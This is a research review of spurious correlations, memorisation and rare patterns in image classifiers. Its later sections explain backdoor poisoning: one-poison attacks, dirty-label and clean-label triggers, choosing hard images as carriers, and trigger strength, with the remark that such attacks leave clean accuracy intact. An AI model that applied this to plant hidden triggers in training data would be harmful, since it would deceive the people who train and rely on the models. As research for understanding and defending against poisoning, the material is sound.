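Bayat and colleagues state a theorem for a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy and a weight penalty of strength λ. The number of examples n goes to infinity and λ goes to zero, but slowly enough that λ√n still goes to infinity. The correlation ρ must be above 0.501. Under these conditions the classifier gets every training example right, and its prediction ŷ on a new example depends on the noise:

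if σ_ε → 0, then P(ŷ = y) → 1

if σ_ε stays above zero, d ≫ log n and γ ≫ σ_ε√(d/m), then P(ŷ = a) → 1

Here m is the number of ordinary training examples. A classifier that cannot memorise ends up following the core feature, but one that can memorise follows the spurious feature on every new example if there are enough noise inputs and the spurious feature is strong enough.

The condition d ≫ log n is too weak for the second part. The proof relies on a theorem by Puli and colleagues that requires that fewer than one in ten examples be exceptions and that d ≥ C k log(3n), where k is the number of exceptions and C is a constant. With 1,000 examples and 50 exceptions, k log(3n) is about 400, while log n is about 7.

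The construction in Puli and colleagues' proof shows why the number of exceptions matters. With k exceptions and d noise inputs, it sets the noise weights to a multiple of the sum of the exceptions' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. If each noise input has variance 1, an exception's own noise adds about d to its margin, while overlap with the other exceptions' noise changes a typical margin by about √(kd) in either direction. With 50 exceptions and 10,000 noise inputs, the first effect is 10,000 and the second about 700, so the classifier can memorise each exception almost separately. With 50 noise inputs, both are about 50 and the method fails. If exceptions far outnumber noise inputs, no choice of noise weights can help all of them at once, and the classifier has to use the core feature.

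The corrected condition makes the theorem a more useful guide to real data, because memorisation now replaces learning only when a model has enough spare detail for each exception. A deep network can easily memorise the 240 exceptions in Waterbirds. It might not do so if half the images were exceptions, but then the background would not help predict the type of bird anyway.

Bayat and colleagues also found some direct evidence of memorisation in Waterbirds. They estimated memorisation scores for its training images with an approximation that avoids repeated retraining. After ordinary training, the scores were higher for birds on mismatched backgrounds than for birds on matching ones.

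### Memorisation-aware training

If memorisation hides the network's failure on the exceptions, predictions from a network that has not trained on them should reveal it. Bayat and colleagues use this in memorisation-aware training (MAT). They first train two networks on random halves of the data with a procedure that encourages both to rely on shortcuts. Each network then predicts the labels of the half it has not seen. After adjusting these predictions for how often each one turns out to be right, they add the logarithm of the resulting probabilities to the logits of a new network while it trains:

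L = average of ℓ(softmax(f(x) + log p_held-out(x)), y)

where f(x) are the new network's logits and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss.

Suppose the held-out prediction for a waterbird on land is 0.1 for "waterbird" and 0.9 for "landbird". If the new network's logits are equal, the shifted probability of the correct class is 0.1 and the residual is 0.9. To reach a shifted probability of 0.9, the network's logit for "waterbird" has to exceed its logit for "landbird" by 4.4, twice the gap needed without the shift. A landbird on land with the same held-out prediction starts with a residual of only 0.1. Because the shift in effect already accounts for the background, training pushes the new network to rely less on the background and more on the bird.

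The table shows worst-group accuracy on four datasets. In CivilComments, the task is to recognise toxic online comments, and mentions of demographic groups are the spurious feature. For the first two columns of results, the researchers used group labels on a separate validation set to choose the settings and decide when to stop training. For the last two, they had no group labels.

| Dataset | Ordinary training, validation labels | MAT, validation labels | Ordinary training, no labels | MAT, no labels |
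|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 88.1% | 66.4% | 88.1% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 90.5% | 54.3% | 89.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 74.6% | 67.9% | 73.0% |
| CivilComments | 69.5% | 74.0% | 67.2% | 68.1% |

With validation labels, MAT slightly outperformed group DRO on all four datasets, even though group DRO also used group labels on the training data. On Waterbirds, two other methods did better than MAT, reaching about 90%, and MAT lowered average accuracy from 97.3% to 90.4%. Without any labels, MAT did no better on Waterbirds than group DRO with groups inferred from the same two networks, each trained on half the data. Much of the gain may therefore come from the held-out predictions rather than from how MAT uses them.

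MAT also made the memorisation scores lower and more even across groups. This fits the explanation, but it also fits the reverse order, in which the network first learns to recognise birds for some other reason and then has less left to memorise. The shift alone might not prevent memorisation in very long training. In a small demonstration, Bayat and colleagues showed that a shift that grows with the weights changes the classifier that training converges to, whereas reweighting does not. But the shift in MAT is fixed for each example, so its influence should fade as the logits grow. Bayat and colleagues stop training when validation accuracy on the worst group no longer improves, and this early stopping may be an important part of the method.

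### Finding exceptions by their early errors

Other methods identify the exceptions before the network memorises them. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) trains a network for a limited number of epochs and collects the training images that network misclassifies. It then trains a second network on a dataset that repeats those images many times. This raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA.

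The set of early errors contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19.1% of the set. The shares that Liu and colleagues report imply that more than half of the set was waterbirds on water, which follow the shortcut. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network got these wrong because waterbirds are the rarer class, at 23% of the training images. Repeating the waterbirds on water still helped, since removing them from the set lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7%.

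When Liu and colleagues replaced every image in the set with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86%. In the line experiment, by contrast, choosing different images within the same class changed the result almost completely. In Waterbirds, an exception seems to be useful because it contradicts the shortcut, and its difficulty relative to other exceptions matters little.

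How long the first network trains matters much more. Worst-group accuracy was high when it trained for 40 to 60 epochs, and lower when it trained for less or more. If training is too short, the network's errors are not specific enough to the shortcut, and if it is too long, the network has memorised the exceptions and no longer gets them wrong. Liu and colleagues found a good stopping point using a validation set with group labels. When they chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy was only 62.5%. A validation set of 119 images with group labels was enough to bring it back to 86.9%, so the method needs few labels, but someone still has to know what the spurious feature is.

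Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, give a theoretical reason why early outputs separate the groups. In a two-layer network with squared-error loss, they proved that early in training

contribution of the core feature ∝ ‖v_c‖² × n_c/n

contribution of the spurious feature ∝ ‖v_s‖² × (n_follow − n_contradict)/n

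where v_c and v_s are the two features as vectors, n_c is the size of the class, n_follow is the number of its examples with the spurious feature, and n_contradict is the number of examples of the other class with that feature. For waterbirds and water, the counts are 1,113 for the core feature and 1,057 − 184 = 873 for the spurious one. By this formula, the network's output depends more on the water than on the bird if the water's squared strength is more than about 1.3 times the bird's. The output then moves towards the correct label for waterbirds on water and away from it for waterbirds on land, which puts the two groups in separate clusters.

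Yang and colleagues therefore cluster the outputs within each class after one or two epochs and sample more often from the small clusters. On Waterbirds, clustering after the second epoch raised worst-group accuracy from 62.6% to 91.6%, slightly above the 89.9% they report for group DRO with full group labels. They used validation labels to choose the epoch, but had to search only the first two.

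They also applied the method to a subset of ImageNet with no labelled spurious feature. The clusters showed that the network associated green leaves with insects and misclassified many frogs on leaves as insects. Heat maps indicated that it still relied on the leaves at the end of training. After resampling, accuracy on the rare group of frogs rose from 80.8% to 92.3%. This case is more natural than Waterbirds, where researchers created the correlation by pasting birds onto scenes.

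Early errors are a less reliable guide when the network learns both features at the same time, as Qiu and colleagues found on their harder staircase data. The Waterbirds results depend on networks learning the background much faster than the difference between the two kinds of bird.

### Blurring the images after training

Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, looks for the exceptions after training has finished, when their loss is no longer noticeably higher than that of other images. Kumar reasons that a small change to an image should not alter a prediction based on a rule shared by thousands of images, but should easily alter a memorised one. To test this, Kumar blurred every Waterbirds training image over a width of 21 pixels, about a tenth of the image's width, and recorded whether the trained network changed its prediction.

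The prediction changed for 70.7% of landbirds on water and 69.6% of waterbirds on land, but for only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Most of the 462 images whose prediction changed still had a background that matched the bird, because such images are much more common. The table compares these 462 images with the early errors in Just Train Twice, using counts calculated from the published percentages.

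| Group | Early errors, Liu and colleagues | Changed by blurring, Kumar |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | about 4 | about 255 |
| Landbird on water | about 69 | about 130 |
| Waterbird on land | 49 | 39 |
| Waterbird on water | about 136 | about 37 |

Kumar then split each class into images that had changed and images that had not, and retrained with equal sampling from the four resulting sets. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when sampling used the true groups. Most of the gain was for waterbirds on land. Accuracy on landbirds on water rose only from 77.8% to 81.0%, compared with 89.7% using the true groups. The method uses no group labels and does not require choosing a stopping epoch, but the results come from one dataset and one training run, with no direct comparison to the early-error methods. Gains from different papers are also hard to compare,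 because worst-group accuracy after ordinary training on Waterbirds ranges from 57% to 73% across these papers.

The changed predictions are better evidence of conflict with the background than of memorisation. Blurring removes fine detail, such as the shape of a beak, and leaves broad areas of colour, such as forest or sea. Suppose the bird adds 3 to the score for the correct class and the background adds or subtracts 2, so an exception scores 1 and an ordinary image scores 5. If blurring halves the bird's contribution and leaves the background's unchanged, the exception's score drops to −0.5 and its predicted class changes, while the ordinary image's score drops to 3.5 and its predicted class stays the same. The network in this example has memorised nothing, and it recognises the bird but also gives the background some weight.

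Blurring the birds in test images would help separate the two explanations. The network cannot have memorised a test image, so if blurring changes its predictions on correctly classified exceptions as often there as in the training set, conflict with the background is enough to explain the result. Kumar's preliminary finding that the method works less well earlier in training doesn't show which explanation is right, because the network still misclassifies most exceptions at that stage, and blurring the bird doesn't change an error based on the background. For rebalancing the data, the reason the predictions change may not matter, since the images picked out contradict the shortcut under either explanation.

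### Opposite effects of hard examples

Hard examples can make a network keep relying on a spurious feature in two ways. In the line experiment, the hard examples contain the line, and the network learns to use it to fit them. In Waterbirds, the hard examples are the birds whose background doesn't match their label, and the network memorises them. Once it has done so, no other training examples discourage it from relying on the background.

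The two cases therefore need different repairs. Removing the hard examples removes the main reason the network relies on the line, but in Waterbirds it could also remove many of the 240 images that train the network not to rely on the background. Repeating the hard examples would strengthen the shortcut if any of them carry the spurious feature. A difficulty score such as EL2N ranks both kinds of example as hard, so choosing a repair requires evidence of whether the hard examples follow the shortcut or contradict it.

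## Stray patterns in one to ten training images

In Waterbirds, the background matches the label in 95% of the training images, but a network can also learn a spurious feature that is extremely rare. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a fixed pattern to as few as one of 60,000 training images and measured a change in the network's predictions. They chose the images at random, so most of them were not especially hard. Their result seems to conflict with the line experiment, in which even 100 easy images with the line produced almost no shortcut.

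### The spurious score

The images came from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). In each experiment, Yang and colleagues picked a target class, such as "airplane", and added the same pattern to between 1 and 5,000 of its images (at most 1,000 in CIFAR-10). Three of the patterns were small marks. Three were faint, medium and strong versions of random noise over the whole image, which they drew once and then kept fixed. The seventh resembled a handwritten 1, to test a pattern that overlaps with another class's core feature. In each setting, they trained five networks with different random seeds, using a ResNet20 for CIFAR-10 and simpler, fully connected networks for the other two datasets.

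The spurious score is the share of test images on which adding the pattern raises the probability of the target class by more than 1/K, where K is the number of classes:

spurious score = share of test images x with p_target(x + pattern) − p_target(x) > 1/K

All three datasets have ten classes, so the threshold is 0.1. With the strong noise, going from zero to three carriers raised the score significantly on every dataset and for both target classes tested. In some settings, a single carrier was enough.

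The spurious score can be high even if the network labels every image correctly. Suppose a network gives a photograph of a cat 0.90 for "cat" and 0.04 for "airplane", and adding the pattern changes these to 0.80 and 0.15. The image counts towards the spurious score but not towards Mulchandani and Kim's spurious misclassification rate, because the network still labels it "cat".

Yang and colleagues also measured accuracy on test images from the other classes after adding the pattern. Networks trained without any carriers already did worse on these images than on clean ones, especially with the strong noise. Accuracy began to fall further at around 10 to 100 carriers, or roughly 0.02% to 0.2% of the training data, though in some settings it stayed about the same even with many more. Accuracy on clean test images hardly changed, staying between 87.6% and 89.3% for all the CIFAR-10 networks.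 There is therefore evidence that one to three carriers shift the predicted probabilities, but not that fewer than about ten cause extra errors.

### Ten photographs in NICO++

A natural background can have a similar effect. NICO++ contains photographs of 60 kinds of object in six contexts, such as autumn, grass or dim light. Yang and colleagues removed one context from the training data, then put back a few photographs of one class in that context, for example airplanes in autumn. They trained a ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet and counted how many test photographs of other objects in autumn it labelled "airplane".

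They ran nine such trials with different contexts and classes, each repeated five times. Ten photographs, under 0.02% of the data, significantly increased the number of these errors in five of the trials, and 100 photographs did so in all nine. A significant increase can still be small, but these errors are changed labels, so the result does not depend on how sensitive the spurious score is. The test is also strict in that no other class appeared in the chosen context during training, so the network had no exceptions to learn from.

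### How random carriers can matter

When carriers are chosen at random, the chance of including at least one image from the hardest tenth of the class is 27% with three carriers, 65% with ten, and almost 100% with a hundred. Hard carriers could therefore contribute to the errors that appear between 10 and 100 carriers, but they probably don't explain the shift at one to three.

The size of the pattern is a better explanation. Yang and colleagues measured it as the length of the difference between an image with the pattern and the same image without it, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Across the seven patterns, average length correlated with average spurious score at 0.98 on CIFAR-10, 0.91 on MNIST and 0.84 on Fashion-MNIST.

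A linear classifier shows why a pattern's length matters so much. One gradient step on a carrier changes the weights in proportion to the residual times the pattern, so adding the pattern to a test image then changes the score in proportion to the residual times the pattern's squared length. The table compares the CIFAR-10 patterns with a one-pixel-wide line in one colour channel, as in the line experiment. On a mid-grey image, that line changes 32 values by 0.5 each, so its squared length is 8.

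| Pattern on CIFAR-10 | Length | Squared length relative to the line |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest mark | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| Middle mark | 2.57 | 0.8 |
| Largest mark | 4.34 | 2.4 |
| Faint noise | 7.72 | 7 |
| Medium noise | 14.54 | 26 |
| Strong noise | 23.20 | 67 |
| One-pixel line, mid-grey image | 2.83 | 1 |

If the residuals are equal, one image with the strong noise changes a linear classifier's response to the noise as much as 67 images with the line change its response to the line.

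The strong noise probably also makes its carriers hard. It changes pixel values by about 0.42 (root mean square), which hides much of the photograph. Networks trained on clean images are less accurate on such images, which supports this. An easy photograph of an airplane may have a large residual once the noise covers it, with the noise as the clearest feature left. The line covers only a thin strip, so Mulchandani and Kim's easy carriers stayed easy.

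The results for small marks fit the line experiment better. ResNets did not learn the largest mark from randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images, even by the sensitive spurious score, although that mark is longer than the one-pixel line. A ResNet20 did learn the line from 100 hard images, well enough to misclassify nearly all of another class. The comparison is not exact, because randomly cropping and flipping the training images can move or cut off a mark near the edge but leaves a line down the middle near the middle. Fully connected networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST did learn the largest mark from fewer than 100 images containing it. A network's size did not predict its sensitivity. VGG16, with 134 million weights, was slightly less affected than a ResNet20 with 270,000.

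Hartley and Tsaftaris (2022), in *Unintended memorisation of unique features in neural networks*, came closer to testing the effect of the carrier's difficulty. Concerned about cases such as a patient's name left on one X-ray, they put a 5-by-5-pixel letter in the corner of a single training image. They compared how the trained network responded to that letter and to random patches. In the strongest of 100 MNIST cases, the network gave training images of the carrier's class an average probability of 0.50 for that class with the letter and 0.44 with a random patch. Other cases showed no such effect, and results for the same carrier varied with the random seed.

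They also compared carriers with high and low self-influence, which measures how much training on an image affects the network's prediction for that image. Self-influence had a correlation of 0.43 with the memorisation of the letter on MNIST, and none on Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10. One reason may be that the letter itself makes an image influential. Adding it to the MNIST image with the lowest self-influence raised that image's value from 10⁻¹³ to 75,000, while the image with the highest went only from 66,000 to 75,000. This compares only two images, but it suggests that a unique mark can almost erase the difference between an easy carrier and a hard one. Self-influence also differs from EL2N, and a weak response to one letter is a much smaller effect than the near-total misclassification in the line experiment.

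### The jump near zero frequency

Yang and colleagues used linear regression to study why a few carriers can have a large effect. In their model, the core feature is a vector of squared length A that points one way for positive examples and the opposite way for negative ones. A share γ of the positive examples also contains a pattern of squared length S. Random noise has variance σ_c² in the core inputs and σ_s² in the spurious inputs, and λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. Solving their equations for small γ shows that adding the pattern raises the output by about

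Δ ≈ [u / (u + A)] × [(γS/2) / (v + γS/2)], where u = σ_c² + λ and v = σ_s² + λ

The paper's printed formula has S instead of A in two terms. This appears to be a mistake, because the equations in the paper's proof give the version with A.

The second factor rises from 0 towards 1 as the pattern becomes more common, and reaches one half when γ = 2v/S. If S is 500 times σ_s² and there is no penalty, this happens when 0.4% of the positive examples have the pattern. If the spurious inputs also contain no noise, v is zero and the factor equals 1 for any γ above zero. The response then jumps from zero to its full size with the first example that has the pattern, because no other example uses those inputs and a large weight on them adds no error elsewhere.

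The first factor is the average error that the core feature alone leaves on positive examples. With no penalty and σ_c² = 1, this error is 0.1 when A is 9 and 0.5 when A is 1, so a faint core feature leaves more error for the pattern to fit. The model is consistent with the residual account of hard carriers, although all its carriers come from the same distribution. It describes only the final solution, not how long training takes to reach it, so it can't be used to predict how many carriers a network needs to learn the pattern within 70 epochs.

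### Weight decay, input noise and deletion

The formula also shows why a penalty on large weights can help. With A = 1, σ_c² = 0.5, S = 5, σ_s² = 0.01 and a pattern on one positive example in a thousand, raising λ from 0 to 0.1 cuts the response to the pattern from 0.067 to 0.008, but lowers the response to the core feature only from 0.67 to 0.63. Using a rare feature lowers the total error very little, so even a small penalty outweighs the benefit.

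Adding random noise of variance λ to the training inputs gives exactly the same weights in linear regression, since it increases u and v by the same amounts. In their analysis, noise also lowers accuracy, but the test inputs contain it too.

Both methods reduced the effect in real networks, but neither removed it completely. On Fashion-MNIST with the largest of the small marks, Yang and colleagues found settings that lowered the spurious score and raised accuracy on patterned images with little loss of accuracy on clean images. Gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update, did not help without lowering accuracy. Hartley and Tsaftaris found that dropout (switching off random neurons during training), data augmentation and batch normalisation did not prevent memorisation of the letter and often coincided with higher scores. They averaged only over images whose letter the network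 had memorised, so these averages do not measure how often memorisation occurred.

A penalty does not always affect a network the way it affects linear regression. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) reports that a two-layer network with more weights than it needed kept a substantial spurious correlation even when the penalty was almost zero, in sharp contrast to the paper's result for linear regression. The spurious features in that study were common, so the finding does not contradict the benefit of weight decay for rare ones.

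Yang and colleagues tried two ways of removing the carriers' effect after training. They continued training for another 70 epochs without the carriers, and separately used influence functions, which estimate how the weights would differ if certain examples had been absent. Neither method changed the spurious score much. The first probably failed because the remaining images never contain the pattern and the network already fits most of them. Their residuals are therefore mostly small, and they provide little gradient to undo the network's response to the pattern. The influence estimate relies on a linear approximation that can be unreliable in deep networks. Retraining from scratch without the carriers would avoid both problems, but it would mean repeating all of the training.

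### Membership inference

Rare patterns can also reveal which images were in the training set. In a membership inference attack, someone uses a model's outputs to guess whether it trained on a particular example. Yang and colleagues trained a second network on similar data, fitted a simple classifier to tell that network's training images from unseen ones, and applied the classifier to the original network. When only a few training images contained the pattern, the attack was generally more accurate on those images than on all images, including in some cases where the network's accuracy on test images with the pattern had not fallen.

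From the description of the set-up, all the carriers in this comparison seem to have been training images. If so, an attack that often guessed "member" would score well on them, though that bias would not explain why the advantage was greatest when there were few carriers. Comparing the carriers only with ordinary training images would give a better estimate of the extra risk.

### A proof for one poisoned example

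An attacker can choose a much stronger pattern than a stray mark. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that one poisoned example can then be enough to plant a backdoor. The attacker does not need to see the training data, but must know the training method, the number of clean examples n, a limit R on their length, and a limit B on the size of the model's outputs.

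The attacker picks a random direction and adds one example of length r in that direction, with the label +1. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to most examples. Let τ be an upper limit on the cosine of the angle between it and any clean example. The proof for linear classifiers uses the hinge loss, which is zero once an example's margin reaches 1, with C as the weight of the loss relative to the penalty. If the poisoned example's score were still below 1 after training, the example would contribute Cr to the weights along its own direction, and the clean examples could cancel at most CnτR. Its score would be at least Cr(r − nτR), which exceeds 1 if

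r > ½ (nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C))

This contradicts the assumption, so the classifier must have fitted the poisoned example. Adding B copies of that example to any test input then raises the input's score by at least B, which is enough to make the score non-negative.

The guarantee can require a very long poisoned example. With 1,000 clean images of 784 pixels, τ has to be about 0.16 to hold for all of them with 99% probability, which makes the poisoned example about 160 times as long as the longest clean one. If the clean data have no component in some direction, τ is zero for that direction and a length of 1/√C is enough. In that case, the poisoned linear classifier behaves exactly like a clean one on ordinary data.

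In experiments on seven datasets, much shorter poisoned examples worked. On CIFAR-10, with vehicles and animals as the two classes, the poisoned example was no longer than the longest clean image, and the model gave the attacker's label to every test image with the trigger. The trigger was about four times as long as the longest clean image. Peinemann and colleagues did not study whether a filter for unusual data would catch the poisoned example or the trigger.

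For ReLU networks, which set negative values to zero between layers, the proof requires very wide layers without bias terms, squared-error loss and weights that stay close to their random starting values. The attacker also needs a limit on how sharply the output changes near the poisoned example. Without biases, doubling the input doubles the output, so a large enough trigger makes the network respond to any test image as if it were a scaled-up copy of the poisoned example.

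The poisoned example contains only the pattern, so it is an extreme case of a hard carrier. In the linear model with inputs c and s, its c would be zero, so only the spurious weight could fit it. The trigger is also strong enough to overwhelm the core feature at test time. The proof shows what an attacker can do with one example under these conditions, but not that a faint mark on one ordinary photograph would change any labels.

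Neither the proof nor the 2022 experiments cover transformers, the networks behind current language models and many image models. Published poisoning tests on language models have used hundreds of documents rather than one, and no one appears to have published a retest of the rare image patterns on recent architectures. Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, found that image transformers with enough pre-training were more robust than convolutional networks on three datasets with common spurious features. They attribute this to transformers generalising better from the exceptions, the training images in which a spurious feature appears without its usual class. A stray pattern that appears in only one class has no exceptions, so that advantage may not carry over.

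## Backdoor triggers placed on hard images

An attacker can choose which images carry a trigger, so poisoning studies provide separate evidence on whether the difficulty of those images matters. Their results seem contradictory at first. Triggers on hard images can work much better than triggers on random ones, yet several successful defences find poisoned examples by looking for those the network learns unusually easily.

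### Altered and correct labels

In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to images from other classes and changes their labels to the target class, so a frog with a small coloured square is labelled "airplane". In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged. Someone checking the dataset can easily notice a frog labelled "airplane", but an airplane with a small mark looks unremarkable.

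The linear classifier with inputs c and s shows how the label affects a carrier's difficulty. Suppose the core weight is 1, there is no bias, and every carrier has the positive label and a trigger of size 1. For each carrier, the table gives the residual before the classifier has learned the trigger, and the trigger weight then needed to raise the carrier's score to at least 2.

| Carrier | c | Residual | Trigger weight needed | Negatives with the trigger get the wrong label if |
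|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear image, correct label | 3 | 0.05 | 0 | never |
| Faint image, correct label | 0.2 | 0.45 | 1.8 | c > −1.8 |
| Faint image, altered label | −0.2 | 0.55 | 2.2 | c > −2.2 |
| Clear image, altered label | −3 | 0.95 | 5 | c > −5 |

The faint image is harder to fit when the labels are correct, but the clear image is harder when its label is altered, because its core feature is strong evidence against that label. The difficulty grows as the model learns the core feature better. If the core weight rises to 2, the residual on the clear image with an altered label rises to 0.998, and only the trigger can bring it down. A dirty-label attack on random images therefore already puts the trigger on hard images, so choosing which images to use should matter less than it does in a clean-label attack.

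### Forgetting events in poisoned data

Xia, Li and colleagues tested whether every poisoned example contributes equally to a dirty-label backdoor (*Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks*, 2022). They added poisoned examples to the CIFAR-10 training set, increasing its size by 5%, and trained VGG-16, a 16-layer image network, on the result. They counted forgetting events for the poisoned examples, treating the attacker's label as correct. The network never forgot 66.1% of the poisoned examples, forgot 17.0% once and forgot 16.9% at least twice.

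They then removed more and more of the poison, starting with the least-forgotten examples. Removing up to 40% hardly changed the attack success rate. The rate fell somewhat between 40% and 60%, although the network had never forgotten any of the examples removed by that point. Beyond 60%, the rate fell rapidly. When they removed examples at random instead, the rate fell from the start.

*Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2023), a later version of the work, averaged five runs with the smaller VGG-13. About 62% of the poisoned examples had no forgetting events, and removing just under 60% of the poison, least-forgotten first, had a negligible effect on attack success. Removing the most-forgotten examples first weakened the attack more than removing examples at random. The two versions report different results for removing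 40% to 60% of the poison, but in both, a large share of it could be removed with almost no effect on the attack. Those examples may still be harmful on their own, which the test doesn't measure.

When Xia and colleagues added more poisoned examples, the number that the network forgot more than once stayed about the same, and almost all the additional examples were ones it never forgot. They suggest that the network learns the trigger sooner when more examples contain it, which hides the differences between images. This fits the residual account, because a larger total pull on the trigger weight makes it grow faster, which shrinks the residual of every example that carries the trigger.

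Concentrating the poison on forgettable examples helped the attack only moderately. On CIFAR-10, it raised the success rate by 2 to 5 percentage points, or reached the same rate with 47% to 75% as many poisoned examples. The comparison favoured random selection, since Xia and colleagues took the best of 30 runs with random examples but the best of only three with selected ones. In the later version, with poison equal to 1% of the clean data, the attack succeeded 92.3% of the time with an improved selection method and 87.1% with random images. One would expect gains of this size if altered labels had already made most of the poisoned images hard.

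Forgetting counts measure difficulty after the attacker has added the trigger and changed the label, so they don't show whether the original image was hard. Li and colleagues tested different triggers and concluded that an example's usefulness to the attack depends on the combination of image and trigger, not on the image alone. The useful examples also tended to have low curvature, meaning that adding the trigger changed the gradient of the loss relatively little. Earlier research had associated low curvature with typical, uncluttered images. If that also holds here, clear images may work better for the attack when the label is changed, as in the linear example. The evidence is weak, though, because the 500 images with the lowest curvature worked better than the 500 with the highest but worse than 500 random ones.

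### Hard images with correct labels

A clean-label attack more closely matches the line experiment, because the carriers keep their original labels and all belong to one class. *Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) begins with a test much like Mulchandani and Kim's. They ranked the images of one CIFAR-10 class by EL2N score and put a trigger on a tenth of the class, or 500 images, starting at the easiest image or at the 30th, 60th or 90th percentile of difficulty. The attack on a ResNet18 (an 18-layer image network) succeeded more often when the carriers were harder. This independently supports the line experiment, using a different network and artificial pattern.

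In their main experiments, Nguyen and colleagues assumed an attacker who supplies the images of one class and knows nothing about the other classes or the network. They tried four substitute measures of difficulty because such an attacker can't calculate EL2N scores. For a ResNet18, the table gives the attack success rate with random carriers and the range of rates across the four measures with hard carriers. Poisoning 5% of the class means altering 250 images, or 0.5% of the training set.

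| Trigger | Random, 5% of class | Hard, 5% of class | Random, 20% of class | Hard, 20% of class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 30.8% | 75.6–90.0% | 78.3% | 91.4–99.3% |
| Faint overlay of another image | 28.9% | 43.0–47.7% | 44.3% | 61.7–67.8% |
| Wave pattern | 50.3% | 65.1–81.7% | 78.5% | 86.5–90.5% |

Placing the patch on 250 hard images worked about as well as placing it on 1,000 random ones. Hard images did better than random ones in every comparison, though the gains were smaller for the overlay and the wave pattern, which cover the whole image. Accuracy on clean test images stayed between about 94% and 95%, so an ordinary accuracy check would not have revealed the attack.

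As expected, triggers also succeeded less often when the labels were left unaltered. With 500 random carriers, these three triggers had success rates between 38% and 61%, while Li and colleagues report 87.1% for about as many random examples with altered labels. This comparison is only approximate because the networks and triggers differ between the studies.

Random carriers are a less extreme comparison than the 100 easiest images in the line experiment. About 25 of 250 random images come from the hardest tenth of the class, which may partly explain why random carriers worked at all. The hard sets are also less extreme than a ranking by EL2N would produce. One substitute measure had a correlation of only 0.50 with EL2N, so some of its "hard" images were probably unusual for their class but not difficult for the network. Both differences would tend to make the measured gap smaller than the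 gap between the easiest and hardest images.

Wrong labels may complicate this result too, because a mislabelled image with the trigger acts as an altered-label carrier. The pruning results of Paul and colleagues suggest that each CIFAR-10 class has about 50 extremely high-scoring images. If so, these could make up half of a set of 100 hard images but at most a fifth of a set of 250. Wrong labels are therefore less likely to explain the whole effect here than in the line experiment, although Nguyen and colleagues do not report checking for them.

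The effect was much weaker on GTSRB, a collection of traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes. With 5% of the target class poisoned, the patch succeeded 5.7% of the time on random images and between 5.8% and 10.4% on hard ones. For the wave pattern, the rate was 47.6% with random images and between 43.6% and 54.9% with hard ones, so one of the four measures did worse than random selection. Any of three differences could explain the weaker result. The network classified about 99% of clean signs correctly, so even the hardest images in the class may have had small residuals. The poisoned 5% of the class was only about 75 images. The substitute measures relied on photographs very unlike traffic signs.

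### When a stronger trigger weakens the attack

If an attack depends on poisoned examples staying hard to fit long enough to affect the weights, a trigger that makes them too easy could reduce its success. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* that this happens in a class of linear models. Their data come from two overlapping clouds of points, one for each class. The attacker takes a random fraction of the negative examples, adds a trigger of strength α to each and relabels them as positive. The trigger's strength at test time is fixed, because an attacker in the physical world may be limited to, for example, a sticker of a certain size.

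In the linear classifier with a core weight of 1, a clear negative image with c = −3 and an altered label reaches a score of 2 only if the trigger adds 5. This requires a trigger weight of 5 if the training trigger has strength 1, but a weight of only 1 if it has strength 5. A test trigger of strength 1 then adds 5 to the score in the first case but only 1 in the second, which is too little to change the prediction for a clear negative image. The stronger training trigger let the classifier fit the poisoned example with a smaller weight, after which the example's residual was too small to increase that weight further.

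A very weak training trigger fails for a different reason. The classifier would need a large weight to make use of it, and the penalty on large weights discourages that. For squared-error loss, Flynn and colleagues derived the average trigger weight h as a function of α, up to an error that vanishes as the dataset and the number of inputs grow together:

h(α) = Aα / (B + Cα²)

The constants A, B and C do not depend on α. The weight is largest at α = √(B/C), a value that shrinks as the poisoned fraction grows. At r times that strength, the weight is 2r/(1 + r²) of its maximum, or 80% at r = 2, 38% at r = 5 and 20% at r = 10. Logistic loss has no simple formula, but the weight provably still peaks at a finite strength and then falls towards zero at least as fast as (log α)/α.

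Accuracy on clean data rises with the strength of the training trigger. When the trigger is weak, the classifier can fit the mislabelled examples only by distorting its core weights, but a strong trigger lets it fit them separately. Flynn and colleagues observed both effects in a ResNet-18 trained to tell two CIFAR-10 classes apart, with 5% of the data poisoned and results averaged over 25 runs. The proofs cover only linear models with two classes and a trigger almost unrelated to the difference between the classes, so the network results are evidence of a similar pattern but do not test the formula.

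A stronger training trigger weakens the attack only if the test trigger doesn't become stronger too. In the linear model, using the same strength α for both makes the trigger's contribution to the score αh(α) = Aα²/(B + Cα²), which keeps rising towards A/C as α grows. This is consistent with Yang and colleagues' result that longer stray patterns had larger effects, since they used the same pattern in training and testing.

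Flynn and colleagues chose the poisoned images at random, and only the trigger changed how hard they were to fit. Their theory therefore covers how hard an image is to fit after the trigger is added, but not whether hard photographs make better carriers for the trigger than easy ones.

### Defences that look for easy examples

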